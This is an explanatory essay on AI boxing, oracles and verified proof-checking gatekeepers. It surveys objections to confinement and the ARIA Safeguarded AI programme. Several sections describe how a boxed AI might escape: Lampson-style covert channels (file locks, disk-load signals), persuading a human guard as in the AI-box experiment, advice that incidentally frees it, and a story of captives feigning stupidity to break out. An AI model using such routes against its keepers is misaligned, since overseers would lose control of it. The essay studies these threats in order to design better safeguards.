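# Verified gatekeepers and the old objections to AI boxing

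## What boxes, oracles and proof checkers are

AI boxing means confining a powerful AI system so that it can affect the outside world only through a narrow channel that people control. It is an old response to the worry that nobody can be sure what a machine more capable than its makers would do if it were free. People would keep the machine confined and take only its answers. The early writers on Friendly AI, the effort to design AI whose goals are benevolent from the start, rejected boxing in large part because a person would control the channel and the AI could talk to that person. In the 2020s some researchers proposed a stricter arrangement, called a verified gatekeeper, in which a small computer program controls the channel instead. The AI may propose anything, but a proposal takes effect only if it comes with a mathematical proof that it is safe and the program has checked that proof.

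### Boxes and oracles

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founding figure of Friendly AI and an opponent of boxing, gave one of the plainest descriptions of a box on a 2002 web page. In it, an imaginary advocate proposes running the AI on sealed hardware with a single communications channel to the original programmers, who would keep it inside until they were convinced it was safe. The box needs a channel because a machine with no outlet would be harmless but useless. A human guard at the other end talks to the AI and can release it.

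An oracle is a kind of AI rather than a kind of container. *Thinking inside the box* (2012), a journal paper from the University of Oxford, defines an Oracle AI as one that "does not act in the world except by answering questions". Boxes and oracles are usually used together, but either can be used without the other. An oracle could run on an ordinary networked server and only answer questions because its builders designed it that way, and a box could hold an AI that would do much more than answer questions if it had the means. The paper concludes that oracles may be safer than unrestricted AI but are still potentially dangerous. Part of the difficulty is that an oracle can affect the world through people who act on its answers, such as a chemist who follows its recipe for a drug.

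Friendly AI aims to shape what an AI wants, while a box limits what it can cause. ("Wants" is shorthand for whatever goals the system's behaviour pursues, and implies nothing about inner experience.) If a box held perfectly, the goals of the AI inside would not matter. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably safe systems* for putting much more weight on limiting what AI can cause. They say that an AI's computations endanger people only when they lead to harmful actions in the world, and that fine-tuning neural networks towards human preferences is valuable but inadequate, especially when anyone can put an open-source model to malicious use.

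But the two questions are related. An AI with a reason to get out will look for gaps that an indifferent one would never find by accident, so how strong a box needs to be depends on the AI inside it.

### Finding a proof and checking one

A formal proof is a sequence of statements in which every step follows, by fixed rules, from stated axioms or earlier steps. A machine can check each step without understanding the subject. Proofs are useful for confinement because they can be extremely hard to find but are usually easy to check.

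In arithmetic, an answer can also be hard to find but easy to check. The number 2⁶⁷ − 1, or 147,573,952,589,676,412,927, is not prime, because it equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287. Frank Nelson Cole, an American mathematician who died in 1926, is best known for discovering these two factors. Finding them by hand meant a very long search, but checking them takes one long multiplication, which a patient schoolchild could do in an afternoon. The check works the same way even if the factors come from a liar or a lucky guesser. A wrong pair would fail the check, but that wouldn't show whether the number was prime.

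The gap between finding and checking is wider still for proofs in general. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that a proof is a string of symbols, and that the number of candidate strings grows exponentially with the length allowed. An alphabet of k symbols gives kⁿ strings of length n, so ten symbols and a length of one hundred give 10¹⁰⁰ candidates, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The checker reads only the one string it is given. Their example is Metamath, a system for writing formal mathematics, whose verifier can be written in only 300 lines of Python. It can check any proof from the standard axioms of set theory in time proportional to the proof's length.

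This means that a system nobody understands or trusts can do the search. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) compare this to looking for a needle in a haystack, which is hard to find but easy to recognise. They conclude that people need not understand the AI system or its proof, only the few hundred lines of code that check the proof. The top level of their scale of verification methods requires a proof short enough for humans to read, but they consider the level below sufficient for formal proofs. This concedes a lot to machine reasoning, and it is reasonable only if the checker is correct. The checker's small size helps because people can read all of it and prove its correctness separately.

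The search for a proof can still fail. A true statement about safety may have no proof that anyone can find in practice, and the checker can't accept the statement without one.

Computer security used the asymmetry long before anyone applied it to advanced AI. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) describes how an operating system's kernel, the core program that controls the machine, can run code from an untrusted source. The kernel publishes a safety policy, and the supplier sends the code with a formal proof that it satisfies the policy. The kernel checks the proof before running anything. Necula and Lee called this package proof-carrying code. If someone tampers with the package in transit, the kernel accepts the altered version only if it still satisfies the policy.

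Tegmark and Omohundro extend the same arrangement to AI. Even an inscrutable system could be required to supply a safety proof for each action it recommends, and a checker could validate that proof even if the system is misaligned, meaning that its goals don't match those of the people it serves. The AI's goals therefore don't affect whether a proof is valid, but they still affect what the AI submits. If a thousand different proposals would all pass, an AI with bad aims can pick the one that serves those aims best.

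### What a safety proof is about

A proof establishes a particular statement, which may be weaker than one hoped. Necula and Lee's proofs were about code. Many proofs about AI systems similarly relate a program's inputs to its outputs and never refer to anything outside the computer. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) gives the example of adversarial robustness, which means roughly that small malicious changes to an input cannot make the output wrong. Such proofs can be useful, but Dalrymple holds that they cannot establish any physical kind of safety. Proving that a patient won't be poisoned or that a power grid won't fail requires a mathematical description of the patient or the grid.

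Dalrymple and colleagues use the term "guaranteed safe AI" for a family of approaches that combine a world model, a safety specification and a verifier to produce a quantitative safety guarantee.

The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the part of the world that matters for safety. It does not have to be complete or predict everything it covers. For example, people are hard to predict, so the model can include a set of things they might do, and the proof must then hold for every one of them.

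The safety specification is a formal statement of which outcomes are unacceptable, or of how probable they may be. Dalrymple offers an illustration that, slightly simplified, reads:

P(someone is harmed with the AI in control, and would not have been harmed had the AI done nothing) < 1/10,000

To apply this line, somebody has to define "harmed" in terms a machine can evaluate, and the world model has to estimate what would have happened to the same person without the AI's intervention.

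A proof certificate is data supplied with an output that lets a simple program check that the output meets the specification. Cole's two factors are a small certificate that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is not prime. For physical systems, a standard example is the Lyapunov function, which assigns each state of a system a number that keeps falling as the system moves, much as a pendulum's energy falls through friction. If such a function exists, the system settles down. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's May 2026 version of the programme thesis that Dalrymple began, describes training neural networks to find such functions where nobody could write one by hand, while the checker "stays small and trusted".

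The trusted base is everything that must be correct for the guarantee to hold but that the proof does not establish. It includes the checker, the hardware it runs on, the world model and the specification. The Metamath verifier is 300 lines long, but the world model and specification can be enormous by comparison, so the verifier's length is a poor measure of how much a user of a safety proof has to take on faith. Dalrymple calls the world models a "root of trust" and says that teams of humans must therefore audit them. Ammann writes that trust concentrates in the specifications and the assumptions around them as proof search grows more powerful.

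How much a proof has to assume varies greatly with the task. Dalrymple and colleagues sketch several applications, including translating a program from one programming language into another. The specification for that task requires the two programs to behave equivalently and the new one to be free of certain security flaws, and the world model consists of little more than limits on the inputs and on what an attacker can do. The world model for a self-driving car, another of their applications, has to cover other road users, the weather, the road layout and the preferences of the humans involved, and they expect some of it to be learned from data rather than supplied by engineers. A proof could be equally valid in both cases, but the one for the car would depend on far more unproved assumptions.

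Better physics alone would not close this gap. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that even a perfect model of physical dynamics would not be enough to determine whether a given molecule is toxic to humans, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells.

### Two meanings of "gatekeeper"

The word "gatekeeper" has had two nearly opposite meanings in this literature. On Yudkowsky's page of rules for the AI-box experiment, the Gatekeeper is the human guard. The experiment is a role-play in which one person, playing the AI, tries to talk the Gatekeeper into letting it out, and under the rules only the Gatekeeper can decide whether to do so.

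Two decades later, "gatekeeper" meant a safeguard. Dalrymple's thesis for a programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder, describes a gatekeeper as a "targeted AI" that works out the real-world consequences of another AI agent's actions and keeps that agent within agreed limits. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) described the idea to the public in much the same terms and listed funding of £59 million over four years.

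In the workflow that Dalrymple sets out, the verdict comes from a formally verified proof checker, so calling the gatekeeper an AI is a little misleading. Frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models) help to write the world model and the specification, search for proofs, and provide the starting point for training a system that is easier to verify. The proof checker matters most because, if one AI judged another's proposals instead, the worry that something in the box might persuade the guard would largely remain. From here on, "gatekeeper" means only a mechanism that lets an AI's output take effect if, and only if, a proof that the output meets a safety specification has passed the check. "Human guard" refers to the person in the older debate.

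In practice, a gatekeeper in this sense still needs some form of box, since a checked channel offers little protection if the AI has another way to reach the world. Dalrymple and colleagues leave open which containment or boxing methods accompany guaranteed safe AI.

ARIA has become less ambitious about the idea. It originally aimed to help build an international consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers. By May 2026 Ammann, who now directs the programme, thought a timely consensus was less likely. Because frontier AI had advanced faster than the programme expected in its first thesis, it also moved £18 million from fine-tuning AI models to tools for formal modelling and proof. These changes reflect politics and the pace of AI progress, and do not affect the logic of the mechanism.

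That logic bears on the older debate. Yudkowsky's reply to his imaginary advocate includes the sentence "Humans are not secure", and a 300-line proof verifier has no beliefs or sympathies for an AI to manipulate. But people still write the specification, audit the world model and decide what to do with whatever the verifier lets through. For each classic objection to boxing, the question is whether it depends on the guard being human or would apply to any guard. An objection might also fail against the verifier but still apply to the people writing the specification.

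## Why early Friendly AI writers rejected boxing

The arguments against boxing built up over about forty years. The oldest came from computer security, where people in the early 1970s worried that a borrowed program might leak its user's data. Later writers considered machines smarter than their keepers and concluded that no box would hold one. Newcomers still kept suggesting boxes. The *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* from MIRI, the research institute that supports Yudkowsky's work, lists "Can't we just keep the superintelligence in a box" just before a question about whether programmers could simply program it not to harm us.

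The objections to boxing rest on different premises, so someone could accept one and reject another. People tend to merge them into the single claim that the AI would get out somehow. Some of the objections also have less support in the early texts than one might expect.

### Leaks through channels nobody planned

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer could run somebody else's program on private data and be sure that the program would not leak the data. For instance, a firm might run its accounts through an outsider's tax program. The firm has to give the program its figures but does not want the program's owner to see them.

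A confined program could leak data by storing it until the owner next calls the program, or by writing it to a file in the owner's directory. Less obviously, if the owner gets a copy of the bill for the service, the program can encode a few bits in the amount. It can also signal through a file lock, even if it only has permission to read files. If the operating system stops anyone from writing to a file that another program has open, the confined program can open a file to signal a one and close it to signal a zero. An accomplice outside reads each bit by trying to write to the file. With two more files as clocks to keep sender and receiver in step, the program can send a stream of bits.

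In the last leak on the list, the program switches between heavy calculation and heavy disk use, and the accomplice watches how the system's performance changes. This signal is noisy, but information theory provides codes that get a message through a noisy channel reliably. Lampson noted that they work however small the program's effect on the system is, as long as it isn't zero. The message may take a very long time. He called such routes covert channels because nobody intended them to carry information.

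Forbidding the program to call on any other program would block every leak. Lampson dismissed this rule as "quite impractical", since even ordinary input and output involve the supervisor, the part of the operating system that manages the other programs. He preferred a supervisor that the customer trusts. The customer would decide in advance what goes into every channel, including the bill and the load on the system. The supervisor would enforce this, if necessary by slowing the program down or adding pointless disk traffic. If this uses too many resources, the customer can accept some leakage and cap the rate.

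Lampson thought people could build such a supervisor, but its designers must first list every channel. He doubted that anyone would find a rigorous way to do this for a system of even moderate complexity. His own list contained only the channels he had been able to think of.

Lampson's note never mentions AI, and the analogy is imperfect. The leaks it describes need an accomplice who knows the code and is watching for the signal. A newly built AI may have no accomplice, so sending signals through disk traffic would achieve nothing. But its keepers fear any unplanned effect on the world, not only leaked secrets. They would also be relying on their own list of channels to contain a machine that may be better than they are at finding new ones. This objection requires only a gap in the list, which Lampson gave good reason to expect, and does not assume that the AI can persuade anyone to do anything.

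### Advice that nobody can check

According to Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler thought people could keep superhuman machines under rules or in physical confinement, examine what they produced and use it safely. Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, replied that confinement is "intrinsically impractical".

Vinge asks the reader to imagine being confined to a house, with only a thin data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. He had little doubt that within some years of the prisoner's own time, each lasting about half a minute for the masters, the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set it free. He guessed that a machine of this kind would burn out after a few weeks of outside time, which would be tens of thousands of years for the machine. The thought experiment gives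 the prisoner only an advantage in speed. Vinge remarks that a dog's mind might run at high speed for a thousand years without reaching a human insight, and he thought the real prospect was a machine that surpassed people in the way people surpass dogs.

The word "incidentally" is important to the argument because the masters never agree to release anyone. They follow some advice for their own reasons and fail to foresee that it will lead to a release. The objection is therefore that people cannot judge the answers they get, and it applies to a stubborn guard as much as to a gullible one.

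Vinge gives no example of such advice. He relies on the intuition that someone with a very long time to think would find advice that works. This intuition is reasonable if the masters act on advice they do not understand. The argument would be much weaker if they acted only on advice whose consequences they could trace, but they would then have to discard most of what a superhuman adviser could offer.

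Lampson had already encountered a version of this difficulty in ordinary software. Besides leaking data, a borrowed program may fail to do what its supplier promised, and he saw no general technical solution to that "short of program certification". He set the problem aside, observing that a customer with wrong results at least has evidence for a claim against the supplier. Such a claim is of little use if acting on a wrong answer does irreparable damage.

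The same issue came up in 2012, when Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed building "tool AI", which would work roughly like a map program, computing options and displaying them for a person to choose from. In *Reply to Holden on "Tool AI"*, Yudkowsky argued, among other things, that human review gives little protection once a plan is too complicated for the reviewer to foresee its effects. A driver can see roughly what will happen on a suggested route, but someone reviewing a plan to cure a disease may depend entirely on the program's own summary of the consequences. That summary helps only if it mentions the consequences the reviewer would object to.

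### Talking the guard round

Yudkowsky's best-known objection is that the AI would persuade the guard to release it. In the imaginary dialogue on his 2002 page, the advocate of boxing insists that he can always just say no, and the other speaker replies that the AI "would make you want to let it out". Yudkowsky thought that a mind both faster and better than a human one could probably take over a human mind through a text-only terminal. If so, stronger hardware would not help, because the guard could still release the AI.

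The advocate of boxing is confident because he can't imagine an argument that would persuade him to let the AI out. Yudkowsky later answered that this shows only that the advocate hasn't thought of one yet. That seems right, since most people can remember changing their minds for a reason they couldn't have named beforehand. But it doesn't follow that a winning argument exists for every guard, or that an AI could find it in the conversation it is allowed. Yudkowsky offered a bet but had no proof of either claim.

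### The AI-box experiment

For the bet, Yudkowsky would play the AI and the doubter would play the human guard over a private text channel for at least two hours. If the guard did not let the AI out, Yudkowsky would pay. Yudkowsky reports that Nathan Russell played in March 2002 for $10 and David McFadzean in July for $20, and that both let him out.

In 2008 Yudkowsky disclosed three more games. By then people were offering him thousands of dollars if he could talk his way out, and the money tempted him. He won the first and lost the next two, for a total of three escapes in five games. He then stopped, saying that he did not like the person he turned into when he started to lose.

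The first two games had no agreed rules beyond secrecy and the minimum time. Yudkowsky wrote a protocol afterwards as a guide for other players, and says he had followed its rules for the AI player in both games. The AI player may lie and may promise anything inside the story, but may not offer the other player a real bribe. The guard must knowingly and voluntarily choose to release the AI, so tricking the guard into typing the words does not count.

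The guard may refuse to release the AI for any reason or none, and may even drop out of character, but has to keep talking. The guard may not consult a committee or a friend. If the guard asks for a cure for cancer, the AI player can claim to provide one, and the players proceed as if it were real. If the guard wants a week to think, the AI player can announce that a week has passed. The AI player also decides the results of any tests the guard runs on the AI or its inventions.

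Even with only five games played, the 2002 games are some evidence against the doubters' very strong claim that nothing any mind could say would move them. Someone who makes that claim and then opens the box has disproved it in his own case. Yudkowsky chose opponents who made this claim. Before the second game, he asked McFadzean about it directly, and McFadzean answered that, as far as he could imagine, not even a transhuman AI could persuade him to open the box.

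The games are close to worthless as a measure of how often a guard would fail, and Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". Even if the five guards had been a random sample, which they were far from being, three escapes in five would fit a true rate anywhere between about 15 and 95 per cent (the usual 95 per cent confidence interval). Yudkowsky also thought the last three players were more curious than convinced, so the two losses came against a different sort of opponent.

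It is also unclear which way the rules bias the result. The guards in the game faced a human for a couple of hours, while a real guard might face something far more capable for years. But a real laboratory could take precautions that the game forbids, such as letting the guard walk away, requiring several people to agree, or having an independent team test the supposed cure for cancer. A real guard would also have far stronger reasons to refuse than a player, who loses only a little money by giving in, and possibly far stronger temptations, since the cure might be real.

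The secrecy of the games makes their results harder to assess. Neither player may reveal anything except the outcome unless both agree, and nobody has published what was said in Yudkowsky's games. He wanted secrecy because critics would otherwise read the winning argument and decide that it would never have worked on them. But without the argument, outsiders cannot tell whether it would work on anyone outside a game. A player might, for example, let the AI win because a surprising result would make people take the danger seriously, which would not be a reason to release a real AI. Yudkowsky and one of his opponents have denied that he used gimmicks, which is some reassurance, but outsiders cannot verify this.

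Amateurs have kept playing, with mixed results. *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* reports two games, but Tuxedage played the human guard in the first and the AI only in the second. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* is an account by a guard who gave in. In *i played as ai in ai box and it was generally frustrating*, the AI player lost to a guard who found the game uninteresting. One reader of that post suggested that guards simply grant that the AI may well be right and refuse anyway, which the reader thought would mean being bored for two hours if done properly. These players volunteered and then chose whether to write about it, so their reports add examples but don't make it much clearer how often the AI player wins.

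The protocol also leaves out the escape route that Vinge worried about. If the guard accepts a complicated blueprint for a nanotechnology device, the AI player has not won, even though a real AI could use the device to get loose. Yudkowsky suggested a variant in which a third party would read the conversation and decide whether the guard had accepted such a Trojan horse, but said he did not have time to run anything so complicated. The experiment therefore tested whether people can resist persuasion, not how well they can inspect what a boxed AI gives them.

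### Harmless pieces of a harmful plan

Another objection applies even if the guard inspects each answer correctly. Each answer could be harmless on its own, but someone who acted on all of them would carry out a plan that nobody would have approved. In Vinge's bad advice, by contrast, a single answer does the damage and a good enough inspector would catch it.

*That Alien Message*, a story Yudkowsky published in 2008, comes closest to this idea among the early texts. It puts humanity in the box. People in a world full of Einsteins notice the stars flickering in a pattern, one bit per second. The bits encode pictures that arrive ten years apart. Between pictures, people work out the physics of the senders' universe, and they eventually conclude that their own world is a simulation on the senders' computer. The senders are slow and not very bright. Humanity studies their psychology, pretends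 to be stupid and persuades them to grant access to their equivalent of the internet.

Then the humans solve the aliens' version of protein folding and send hidden messages to laboratories that make proteins to order. They pay an unsuspecting helper to mix some vials that arrive in the post. The mixture assembles itself into tiny machines, which build better machines, and humanity escapes. The escape takes three days of the aliens' time and half a billion years of humanity's. That gap in speed is about sixty thousand times larger than the one Vinge imagined.

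The helper with the vials illustrates the objection well by showing what a plan made of innocent-looking parts might be like. Mixing the vials is a small task with no visible connection to an escape, and no one person sees the whole plan. But the story gives no reason to think that careful approval of every part would fail, because no alien ever reviews the full series of outputs and passes each one. The dangerous steps come after the aliens have granted internet access, when the prisoners are already breaking into servers and hiding their messages. Yudkowsky also wrote the story to make a different point, that a sufficiently capable mind could infer far more from a little data than people expect.

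### Boxes too tight to be useful

One could reply to all these objections that the keepers should tighten the box. They could allow fewer words, permit only yes-or-no answers, or bar contact between the AI and anyone who might act on its output. Each of these restrictions also removes some of the reason for building the AI.

Lampson ruled out total isolation because a program that cannot call on anything else leaks nothing but can do very little. Vinge made a related point about rules built into the machine's mind, like Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. He thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less capable than versions without them.

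Neither of them tried to estimate how much usefulness a system must lose to be confined. The loss could be small for some tasks and nearly total for others, and we can't tell which tasks are which from a few remarks about computers in 1973 and imaginary minds in 1993. Somebody who wanted to defend boxing would look for a task narrow enough to confine but still valuable, such as proving theorems in set theory. The early critics barely discuss that possibility.

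### Unsafe goals and other builders

Yudkowsky's deeper objection to boxes was that they address the wrong problem. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a near-book-length design for benevolent AI, Yudkowsky (2001) tells readers to assume that "AIs cannot be forcibly constrained". This assumption is part of a policy of planning for the worst. Someone forecasting a toll bridge's revenue assumes that half as many drivers as expected will turn up, while the engineer designing the bridge assumes ten times as many, most of them in fifteen-ton trucks. Yudkowsky wanted people who design an AI's goals to think like the engineer, and to assume that the machine will become vastly more capable within weeks or hours and that nobody will be able to shut it down.

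The book also criticises what it calls the adversarial attitude, in which people imagine an AI as a resentful servant and add layers of safeguards to control it. These safeguards apply only long after the AI has started to go wrong, and he thought that was too late: "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost." He saw the programmer's job as building a mind that would choose the right thing unprompted, and wrote that anyone who starts thinking in terms of controlling it loses the "Friendship programmer's license".

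Designing an AI's goals as if there were no box is sensible, because goals that are safe without a box will also be safe inside one. But this rule is much weaker as evidence that boxes fail. An engineer can plan for ten times the expected traffic without having any evidence that it will come. The claim that one has already lost if the goals go wrong depends on the box failing, which advocates of boxing dispute. The narrower objection that remains is that a box doesn't change the AI's goals, so the danger lasts as long as the machine exists, and a single failure at any time could release it.

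Yudkowsky objected to safeguards that have to work against the AI's will, not to all safeguards. He argued that a Friendly AI would see the need for precautions, because a programming error or a burst of radiation could turn it into something its current self would regard as unfriendly. Programmers could then honestly ask for its help in building these precautions.

The last objection is that even a perfect box contains only the AI put inside it, while people elsewhere can build AI without one. Vinge expected human competition to favour the freer and more dangerous machines, because every advance in automation gives its users an economic or military advantage. Yudkowsky made a similar case against proposals to give up AI research altogether. He argued that if the careful countries stopped, computing power would keep growing until less careful countries, then factions, and finally a lone hacker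 could build AI. He wrote that he would like to see the world give up nuclear weapons as a test case before he believed in a worldwide halt to computing.

He was arguing against a ban in that passage, and applying the argument to boxing takes an extra step. If the box makes the AI too weak to matter and rivals carry on, a cautious builder is in much the same position as a country that has stopped developing AI. If the boxed AI can still produce something that helps against the rivals' machines, the objection is much weaker. So this objection depends heavily on the objection about usefulness.

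### Writers who thought confinement worth studying

By 2012 several academics had considered the same difficulties and reached a milder conclusion. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, considered creating the first advanced AIs inside simulated worlds from which nothing could leak. He conceded that a perfect seal is impossible, because people must observe a simulation to learn anything from it, and observing it lets information out. He also thought that a superintelligence that wanted to escape would almost certainly succeed. Still, he favoured starting in a simulated world, so that people could learn something about a new system's character before giving it more freedom.

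In *Thinking inside the box*, the Oxford paper on oracles, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined methods of control and found problems with each. They still cautiously preferred oracles to unrestricted AI, which was a reason to keep working on the methods. Their answer to Yudkowsky's question of whether a box could be the solution was close to his own. They differed from him mainly in how much they thought a partial safeguard was worth.

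In *Leakproofing the Singularity* (2012), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy restated Lampson's confinement problem for AI and argued that computer security researchers should take it up. In his version, the task is to keep an AI from exchanging information with the outside, through legitimate or covert channels, unless a confinement authority has authorised the exchange. The definition does not specify what the authority should require before it lets a message through.

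## How a verified gatekeeper decides what to let through

A verified gatekeeper releases only outputs with a checked proof of safety, a rule that Yampolskiy's confinement authority lacks. Designers still have to choose how much of the AI's behaviour a single proof covers and what happens when no valid proof arrives.

### The definition of guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues define guaranteed safe AI as having three parts, each of which must meet a condition. The specification has to encode how much risk society accepts, which people should ideally settle by deliberating together. The verifier has to give a quantitative guarantee that the AI system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. The world model should cover every future effect of the system and its environment that matters to the specification and, where feasible, overstate the range of possible effects.

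A model that overstates in this way is a sound overapproximation, meaning it allows every behaviour the real system can show and possibly more. A model for a self-driving car might let pedestrians step into the road at any moment, though few real ones would. The car may then have to drive very slowly for the proof to succeed.

The paper also states the definition formally. A policy chooses the AI's next action from everything the AI has observed and done so far. The world model takes the current state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what may happen next. It returns a set because modellers often don't know the odds, and the guarantee should hold for all the odds they can't rule out. The specification assigns each pair of policy and world model a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability of an accident. The verifier computes or estimates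 this number, and the system qualifies if the result falls in a permissible range.

Because the number has a limit, an AI can satisfy the specification completely, and then it has nothing more to gain from raising the number. Dalrymple and colleagues insist on the limit to relieve what they call optimisation pressure, since a score with no upper limit would always reward the AI for raising it further.

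The definition covers more than gatekeepers. A verifier may supply either a formal proof or an estimate that approaches the correct value as it gets more computing time. Such an estimate could be badly wrong when somebody needs it. On the paper's 0-to-10 scale of verification methods, only the top three levels give strong guarantees. Even the lowest of these requires a formula for how much of the system's possible behaviour a finite run has covered.

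In a later version of his first thesis for ARIA, Dalrymple was unsure whether AI could find formal proofs for everything the programme needed, so he also wanted to explore certificates that record a run of a randomised estimation algorithm. A program checks that the recorded steps are valid and that the random numbers match a public source. Without the second check, an AI could keep drawing numbers until it got a favourable estimate. Even a valid certificate supports a weaker claim than a proof does, and the designs below all assume a conclusive check.

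### From a frontier model to an approved controller

The first thesis, which Ammann's 2026 version has since revised, starts from a complaint about testing. An evaluation puts a finite set of questions to a model and estimates how often the answers are unsafe. If it turns up unsafe answers, the developer knows there is a problem. If it turns up none, a user may still phrase a request in a way that nobody tested. Dalrymple wanted a guarantee of this form instead:

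for every C in I, P(the AI system behaves unsafely when it starts in conditions C) ≤ p

Here, I is an infinite family of conditions that the system might plausibly meet, and p is the acceptable risk. Testing can't check every condition in an infinite family, but a proof can cover them all, just as a proof in geometry can cover every triangle.

The workflow for reaching such a guarantee begins with several copies of one frontier model. One copy discusses risks and benefits with the people deliberating about the application and proposes changes to the specification. Others talk to trusted experts or work through scientific papers and data, and propose changes to the world model. All the changes go into a version control system like those programmers use for code, where people audit and review every one.

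Another copy becomes the controller for the task, such as balancing a power grid, and another searches for a proof that this controller satisfies the finished specification. The search produces a certificate, which a formally verified checker accepts or rejects. After a rejection, the checking software can return a counterexample or an informative error message. Further training then changes both the controller and the attempted proof, and the controller becomes easier to verify over many rounds. When the checker accepts a certificate, the operator deploys the controller that the certificate covers.

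In Dalrymple's diagram of the workflow, the copies that help with the model and the specification are at most roughly human-level, while those that control and search for proofs may be strongly superhuman. This difference makes sense because the checker will reject a false proof no matter how capable the AI that wrote it, but only the human reviewers can catch a subtly bad line in the world model.

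The specification also needs protection after people have agreed on it, since anyone who can rewrite it can get anything approved. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest formal rules for changing it, which they call provable meta-contracts. One of these might let a new specification take effect only after a vote that follows a defined procedure.

### The sample specification, term by term

Dalrymple's sample specification for an AI controller, given earlier in simplified form, reads in full:

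E_ω∼Ω [ ∃v : Harmed(v)(WorldModel(S ↦ AIController)(ω)) ∧ ¬Harmed(v)(WorldModel(S ↦ DoNothing)(ω)) ] < 10⁻⁴

In the formula, S is an empty slot in the world model where a controller goes, and ω is one way everything unknown might turn out, including the weather, equipment failures and each person's health. WorldModel(S ↦ AIController)(ω) is therefore the history that unfolds if the AI is in control and the unknowns turn out as ω. Harmed(v) is true of a history if person v comes to harm in it.

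The second half runs the model again with DoNothing in the slot and the same ω. Because ω is the same, any difference between the two runs comes from what the AI did, not from luck. The symbol ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and", so the two halves together describe a person who comes to harm under the AI but would have been fine if it had done nothing. The ∃v means that at least one such person exists.

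For any given ω, the statement in the square brackets counts as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. E_ω∼Ω averages these values over all the ways the unknowns might turn out, weighted by how likely each is. The result is the probability that the statement is true, which the specification requires to be below 10⁻⁴, or one in ten thousand.

The same person v appears in both halves of the formula, so the AI can't make up for harming one person by saving a thousand others. But a single victim satisfies ∃v, so a history with one victim counts the same as a history with a million. A designer who cares about the difference would need a second limit for large accidents.

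The formula also doesn't set the period that one run of the model covers. If a run covers a day, a controller exactly at the limit has about a 3.6 per cent chance of harming somebody at least once in a year, assuming the risks on different days are independent. The limit is much stricter if a run covers the controller's whole working life.

The baseline also matters a great deal. Suppose the AI runs a power grid and doing nothing would black out a city. The calculation then excludes everyone the blackout would have harmed, so the AI could harm those same people in some other way without breaking the limit. It might be better to compare the AI with the control system it replaces, though that would be a different specification.

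In an appendix, Dalrymple and colleagues sketch another definition of harm, under which an event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default and an alternative event would have led to a better one. Under the sample formula, an AI doctor that ignores a patient with a treatable disease does no harm, because the patient would have been just as ill if it had done nothing. The appendix's definition counts this as harm, provided the modeller sets the default at the health of a patient who gets ordinary treatment. They present the definition as a starting point and concede that putting it into a complex world model would be, "to put it mildly", a challenge.

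### Approving a controller or checking each action

The workflow above ends with a proof about a whole controller. The proof must cover every situation within the stated conditions, and once the checker accepts it, the controller can act without further checks. Alternatively, the AI can propose one action at a time, with each proposal checked while the system is running. Tegmark and Omohundro allow for both kinds of proof. Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, pursue a third option, which is to prove properties of the software through which an AI agent acts.

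Checking one action can take far less work than proving in advance that a controller is always safe. A controller with thirty on-off sensors may receive any of 2³⁰ (over a billion) readings. A proof about the whole controller has to cover all of them, while a check at run time covers only the reading that has just arrived. Dalrymple gives this as a reason to build a fast verifier into the running system when verifying every case in advance would take exponentially more computation.

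A checker that reviews each action while the system is running has to finish before the action is due, and a refusal may come at an awkward moment. When a controller is rejected before deployment, nobody is relying on it yet and its builders can try again, but when a steering command is rejected on a motorway, the car is still moving. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that switching off a self-driving car's controller in traffic would itself be unsafe, and conclude that a guaranteed safe system needs a trustworthy backup. In his thesis, Dalrymple calls for a backup with stronger guarantees across a wider range of situations, at the expense of some performance.

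The two methods can work together. Even after approving a whole controller, operators can monitor incoming data for signs that the world model was wrong and switch to the backup if they find any. They can also approve the controller for a limited period, since a proof about the next hour is usually much easier to find than a proof about all future time. If nobody has verified the controller again by the end of that period, the system shuts down or moves to a safe mode.

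A gatekeeper that must approve every action is more like a box than one that approves a whole controller, because the AI never gets out. Approving a whole controller is like the plan of Yudkowsky's imaginary advocate, who would let the AI out once its programmers were convinced it was safe.

### A reservoir with a gatekeeper

Suppose an AI controls the inflow to a reservoir whose level must stay at or below 90 units. Each hour the AI adds u units of water, where u is between 0 and 10, and rain adds at most 4. The reservoir also has a backup controller, a simple device already proven safe. It stops the AI's inflow and drains 6 units an hour, so the level falls by at least 2 units an hour even in the heaviest rain.

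The specification is the limit of 90, and the world model contains the arithmetic of the reservoir and the claim about rain. At level h, the gatekeeper allows the AI to add u only if

h + u + 4 ≤ 90

At level 80, the AI may add 6, because the worst possible result is 80 + 6 + 4 = 90. The gatekeeper refuses 8, because the level could reach 80 + 8 + 4 = 92. In a dry hour, adding 8 would only raise the level to 88 and do no damage, but the gatekeeper still refuses because nobody knows in advance how much rain will fall, and the proof must hold for every amount the model allows.

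After the refusal the backup runs for an hour and leaves the level at 78 or lower. The AI can now ask for 8 again and get it, since 78 + 8 + 4 = 90. In this case the AI has lost an hour and at least 2 units of water because of the refusal.

The gatekeeper refuses every request when the level is above 86, even a request to add nothing. At 87, for instance, rain alone could raise the level to 91. The backup therefore has to take over until the level is back at 86 or below, which takes at most two hours, even from 90.

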